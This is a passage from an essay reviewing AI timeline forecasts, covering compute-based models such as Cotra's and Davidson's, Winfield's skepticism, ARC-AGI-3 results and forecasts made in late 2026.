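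Moravec estimated the speed needed to run a mind, but producing one takes much more computing. A machine working at 10^13 operations per second would take about three million years to complete GPT-6 Astra's training run. Even unlimited time on the 2008 machine wouldn't have helped without the training methods that researchers developed later.

Ray Kurzweil's forecast, as Yudkowsky reports it, was also wrong about the hardware. Kurzweil calculated that a $1,000 computer would match the brain's 2 × 10^16 operations per second in 2023. That speed costs about $1 million at New Carlisle's construction rate, which includes buildings and power equipment.

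Yudkowsky admits that his own record is no better. As a teenager in 1999, he named 2020 as the most realistic date for an AI to improve itself beyond human level. He also quotes a rule attributed to the writer Charles Platt, that people always expect human-level AI in about thirty years. In 2020, Cotra forecast 2050, which fits the rule.

Cotra's record is mixed. Astral Codex Ten reports that John Crox checked Davidson's model against Epoch AI's figures. Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and the price of compute, but they expected algorithms to become only about 30% more efficient each year, and the real figure was about 200%. Cotra had relied mainly on a study of image recognition in which the compute needed to match an older network halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, and said she had spent less time on this part of her forecast than on any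 other.

Her assumptions implied that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, but Crox's figures, which are partly projections, put the growth at 10.7-fold. Effective compute would take 22 years to grow by twelve orders of magnitude at the slower rate and 12 years at the faster one. The faster rate also shortens the gap in Davidson's model between automating a fifth of cognitive tasks and automating all of them, from about seven years to four. When Crox put the new figures into Davidson's model, the predicted date for general AI moved from 2043 to 2030.

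This result supports both sides of the earlier dispute. Progress since 2020 has been regular enough for a model based on compute to be useful, and no replacement for deep learning has appeared. Yudkowsky suspected that models built like GPT-3 would stop improving not far beyond its level. Later models improved far beyond that level, though developers also changed how they build and train them. But he was right that growing knowledge would bring the date forward. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, he had offered the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously.

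### Marble and cathedrals

Winfield, by contrast, predicted that robots would not be smarter than humans by 2029, 2039 or 2049, and that Moore's law wouldn't help. It takes 150,000 tons of marble to build a cathedral, he said, but the builders also need a design, and the skills and tools to carry it out. He thought human-level AI would need whole new theories of intelligence and development, and he called the ability to apply learning to completely different problems an elusive goal.

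A test called ARC-AGI-3 measures something close to that ability. It puts the player into small, unfamiliar interactive games without explaining the rules. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, people could solve all the games, and the best AI models scored under 1%. In November, ARC Prize confirmed that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% using a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models. The model scored 70.3% on the standard set-up.

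OpenAI has not published how much compute GPT-6.2 Astra took, but it must have been far less than 10^41 FLOP, because all the AI chips in the world, running at full speed for a year, would perform only about 1.6 × 10^30 FLOP. So learning to handle unfamiliar games doesn't require nearly as much computation as evolution, at least for a model that starts with human writing. The result doesn't show how much compute a simulation would need to produce the same ability without that writing.

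The speed of the change is a reason to be cautious about predicting dates from graphs of compute. At fivefold growth a year, training compute rises only about threefold in eight months, yet the scores rose from almost nothing to 70% or more. Better training methods may explain most of the rise. The games may also be similar enough in difficulty for a modest improvement to solve most of them at once. In either case, nobody could have predicted the date of that jump by extrapolating compute.

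Winfield was right that compute alone isn't enough. Developers also needed good algorithms, a vast amount of human text and many tasks for their models to practise on. But nobody had to supply a complete theory of intelligence, because training produced much of the design. His dates may still be right, since he was talking about robots and considered the body essential to human intelligence. The earliest date is now only about two years away. Success at games on a screen removes one of his reasons for confidence, though it isn't evidence that a robot can learn to do everything a person does.

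AI progress since 2020 therefore supports the claim that, for models that learn by gradient descent from human data, compute is sufficient given a known method. It also fits Karnofsky's idea of a latest date, since AI has become highly capable long before anyone had enough compute to repeat evolution. It provides almost no support for the idea that simple creatures in a simulated world would become intelligent with enough compute, because nobody built these models that way.

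### Forecasts in late 2026

Current forecasts range from a couple of years to several decades, and they concern different milestones. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo moved his central date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. He defines this as an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for programming.

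The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his forecast more sharply. Earlier in 2026, he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he wrote that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was AI's rapid progress in mathematics.

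Ege Erdil, who also estimated evolution's computation from Earth's energy supply, expects a longer wait. In a debate that Patel published two weeks later, he gave about a 20% chance that AI will accelerate its own development and surpass every human expert before 2029. His central estimate for the full automation of work was 2040.

Even short-range forecasts have gone wrong this year. In March, Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence (2026) that her January predictions about AI's programming skills were already much too conservative. In a later post in Planned Obsolescence (2026), she thought AI might also have disproved her prediction that it wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year, though that case was less clear.

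Some evidence also suggests a longer wait. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) describes rapid growth in AI companies' revenue and a breakthrough in mathematics, but also reports that AI still struggles to run a business. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* forecasts that compute will keep growing exponentially until 2030 unless investors lose confidence, governments regulate tightly, or chips and power run short. Automated AI research could instead speed up progress. Faster, Please!'s *A serious paper about the path to superintelligence* quotes Google DeepMind researchers who think it will remain hard to predict when progress will plateau and at what level of ability.
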